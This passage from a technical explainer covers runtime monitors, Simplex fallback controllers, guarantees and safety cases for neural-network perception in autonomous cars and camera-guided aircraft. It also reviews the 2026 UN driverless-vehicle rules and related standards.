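The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of all pictures and caught almost half of the errors. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all pictures, compared with 8.2% if the same number of pictures had been rejected at random. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the pictures that the monitors accepted. The internal-value monitor was the most selective and caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. These figures understate the flight-path monitor's usefulness, because an airline may want to reject a picture from outside the approved range even if the network reads it correctly.

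Dario and colleagues then damaged the pictures with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of pictures. The picture monitor rejected every one of them, while the internal-value monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. But with a medium amount of an effect like frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of pictures, and the picture monitor caught only 6.0 of those percentage points. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

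A monitor for missed road users has a similar problem. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a network that detects road users in lidar data. The monitor uses the network's internal values over four frames to predict whether the network has missed anyone in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead. The network had missed someone in 918 of the 6,019 test frames.

| Share of misses caught | False alarms on the other frames |
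|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 90% |

At the 90% setting, the monitor would raise about 830 correct alarms and 3,300 false ones, so a car that braked at every alarm would stop too often to be usable. Using four frames instead of one reduced false alarms at the 95% setting only slightly, from 82% to 76%. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor as one signal among several rather than as a standalone safety mechanism.

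*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports much better results. Its monitor caught 29 of 31 perception failures that the system had not noticed, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal driving scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, and the true detection rate could be below 80%. The normal scenarios were also designed to be normal, while real traffic contains many unusual but harmless scenes, which are probably the most likely to cause false alarms.

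The National Academies explain that a network may fail to detect that something is new because training teaches it only the features it needs for its task. Suppose every lorry in the training pictures carries its load inside the vehicle. The network then doesn't need to represent loads that stick out, so a lorry with steel pipes extending three metres behind it may produce the same internal values as any other lorry. A monitor that reads those values would detect nothing unusual. Developers can test a monitor on new objects they have collected, but they can't check before release whether these resemble the new objects it will encounter in use.

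Monitors that check the operating conditions can be wrong too. If a car may drive itself only in clear weather and uses a learned component to detect fog, an error in that component can let the car drive itself in fog.

### When stopping is not safe

A monitor is useful only if the machine can do something safe when the alarm sounds. Zheng and colleagues list emergency braking, hovering, aborting the manoeuvre and slowing down as possible responses. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. The car would be safer on the hard shoulder, but it may have to find the shoulder using the camera that has just failed.

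A landing aircraft can't stop, but it can abort the landing and climb away if it is high enough. Suppose it is descending at w metres per second, its engines need t seconds to reach full power, and it then accelerates upwards at a. Before it starts to climb, it loses a height of

wt + w²/2a.

This resembles the car's stopping distance, with a delay followed by braking. For w = 3 m/s, t = 5 seconds and a = 1 m/s², the aircraft loses 19.5 metres. A monitor has to trigger the climb while the aircraft is still above that height. During the last 6.5 seconds before touchdown, the aircraft can no longer avoid the ground, so a safe landing depends on the learned component, a second way of measuring position, or a pilot.

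False alarms are also a bigger problem for such a machine. A taxiing aircraft that stops unnecessarily loses a minute, but an aircraft that aborts a landing uses fuel and has to fly another approach. An aircraft that aborted whenever the three runway monitors rejected a picture would rarely land.

### From a proof to a claim about the machine

Simplex makes the proof smaller, because engineers no longer have to verify the learned controller. The proof still depends on the brakes, the sensors and the monitor working as described. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate two kinds of guarantee that people easily confuse. An abstract guarantee is about a model and the data that engineers used to build it. An operational guarantee is about a real machine in its actual surroundings. Assumptions connect the two:

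abstract guarantee + true assumptions ⇒ operational guarantee.

The stop-sign theorem, for instance, assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 6 m/s². If wet leaves reduce this to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s and may run past the sign. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies because its braking assumption doesn't hold.

An assumption is useful only if someone could find out that it is false. For example, engineers can compare the pictures in use with the calibration pictures to test the assumption that both come from the same distribution, but they have no way to test the assumption that "the environment behaves reasonably."

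Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems published between 2014 and 2024. They labelled each assumption with one or more subjects. About 54% of the labels concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. Explicit assumptions about neural networks, such as a limit on how quickly a network's output can change, were rare.

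Many of these papers may therefore claim safety without stating how good the sensors have to be. The survey can't show how common this is in industry, and Li and colleagues point out that their search probably under-represented papers on perception. They labelled the assumptions by hand, and they may have put some assumptions about sensors and networks under their broad label for models. Some of the surveyed papers may also have left out assumptions to save space.

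Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state which starting states a guarantee covers, how good the sensing must be and what they assume about the network. For guarantees based on data, they recommend giving two probabilities. A single figure, such as "99% safe", doesn't show how much data supports it. A fuller claim might be that at least 99% of taxi runs stay on the taxiway, with 95% confidence. Here, 99% is the minimum probability that a run stays on the taxiway, and the 95% confidence allows for the possibility that the engineers happened to collect unrepresentative data.

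### A safety case for the taxiing aircraft

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, show how to trace a safety claim down to the network in an aircraft that taxis by camera. The aircraft must not veer off the runway, so it should follow the centre line. It must therefore stay within a set distance of the line, which depends on the accuracy of the network's estimates. Engineers can measure the lower steps, using quantities such as the probability of exceeding that distance and the distribution of the network's errors.

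A Simplex monitor would make the argument depend less on the network. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so that it stops within 6.25 metres. The monitor gets the position from a satellite receiver that is accurate to 1 metre, and the heading from a separate sensor. It checks both every tenth of a second, during which the aircraft travels another 0.5 metres. If the aircraft never points more than 35 degrees away from the line and brakes with its wheels straight, it moves sideways by at most

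6.75 × sin 35° = 3.9 metres

before it stops. The taxiway extends 8 metres on either side of the line. Subtracting 3.9 metres for stopping and 1 metre for the receiver's error leaves 3.1. The monitor therefore brakes when the measured distance from the line exceeds 3.1 metres. It also brakes when the measured heading exceeds 25 degrees, which leaves 10 degrees for measurement error and for turning between checks.

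The claim is that the aircraft stays on the taxiway at one named airport, in daylight and on a dry surface.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Check on the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once it brakes, the aircraft stops on the taxiway | Proof from the equations of motion | The brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² | Brake test before each taxi |
| The monitor brakes in time | Proof of the rule and tests of the code | The measured position is within 1 metre of the true one | Trials at surveyed points, and a stop whenever the receiver loses its signal |
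| The monitor uses the right line | Survey of the taxiway | The line has not moved since the survey | A new survey after any repainting or lasting disagreement with the camera |
| The aircraft seldom needs the monitor | The network's errors in trials | Conditions resemble those in the trials | A count of stops, with a limit at which the operator withdraws the system |

The network appears only in the last row. If it works badly, the aircraft will stop repeatedly but will not leave the taxiway. The case is weakest in the second row, because buildings near a terminal can reflect satellite signals and cause position errors of several metres. Trials in the middle of the airfield would not reveal these errors. Without a satellite receiver, the monitor would have to use the camera, and the safety claim would again depend on a bound on the network's errors.

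The case also covers only one hazard. An aircraft that stays on the line can still hit a fuel truck, so its developers would need a separate argument about obstacles.

### What regulators and standards accept as evidence

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The evidence includes an audited safety management system, simulations that meet credibility requirements, track tests and trials on real roads. The vehicles must also record safety data, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting on them after release. UN News reported that the rules would probably take effect about a month after the vote.

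The forum adopted a regulation for approving vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries put into effect through their own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a safety case as well as virtual, track and real-world testing. A formal proof could therefore strengthen a manufacturer's safety case but not replace the tests.

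In a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This suits learned components, because a developer could train a network to pass any fixed test. But it makes the authorities' job harder, because they must judge an argument rather than check a score. After the vote, regulators were still drafting guidance on what counts as sufficient evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

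Industry standards take a similar approach. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case in which evidence and reasoning support every claim, according to the National Academies. It does not set a maximum accident rate. Its third edition, from 2023, added self-driving lorries. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for developers to argue that the AI component meets its safety requirements, using evidence about the training data, the design, the tests and the component's behaviour in use.

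In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to define the conditions in which a component should work. Dario and colleagues cite the agency's recommendation that training data should represent those conditions, but they found it hard to follow with a public set of 12,212 runway pictures, because only 64% of the pictures came from inside the flight path they had defined. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been developing ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. It is a process standard, so the evidence is a record of how developers specified, trained, tested and installed the component. Its first version is intended for networks that stop learning before they enter service.

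Good records of the process make mistakes easier to find, but a developer can follow every step and still produce a network that fails in some conditions, such as at dusk.

### Questions to ask about a "verified" system

Someone reviewing a safety case, or a company's statement that its system is "verified", can ask the following questions:

- **What exactly is the requirement?** "The aircraft stays within 8 metres of the line" is about the machine. "The network's answer does not change when the pixels change slightly" is about one component, and the machine may still be unsafe.
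- **What did the proof use in place of the camera and the network?** It may have used the real network, a table of its errors, a contract or a picture generator. The reviewer then needs evidence that the replacement includes everything the real parts can do.
- **Which starting states and operating conditions does the claim cover, and how often is the machine in them?** Ishii's proof for Autoware, for instance, did not apply to every stretch of the simulated drives.
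- **Does the claim hold in every case or with some probability?** A probability may refer to a picture, a journey or an hour of operation.
- **Who has tested the assumptions on the real machine?** A simulator can't confirm assumptions that its designers built into it.
- **What happens when an assumption fails?** The machine needs to detect the failure in time and have a safe response. The reviewer should trace where the monitor gets its data and look for anything it shares with the learned component.
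- **Which version of the software does the evidence describe?** Retraining makes earlier measurements of the network's errors out of date.
- **Which hazards does the argument leave out?** A proof about the distance to a stop sign doesn't cover a child who runs into the road.
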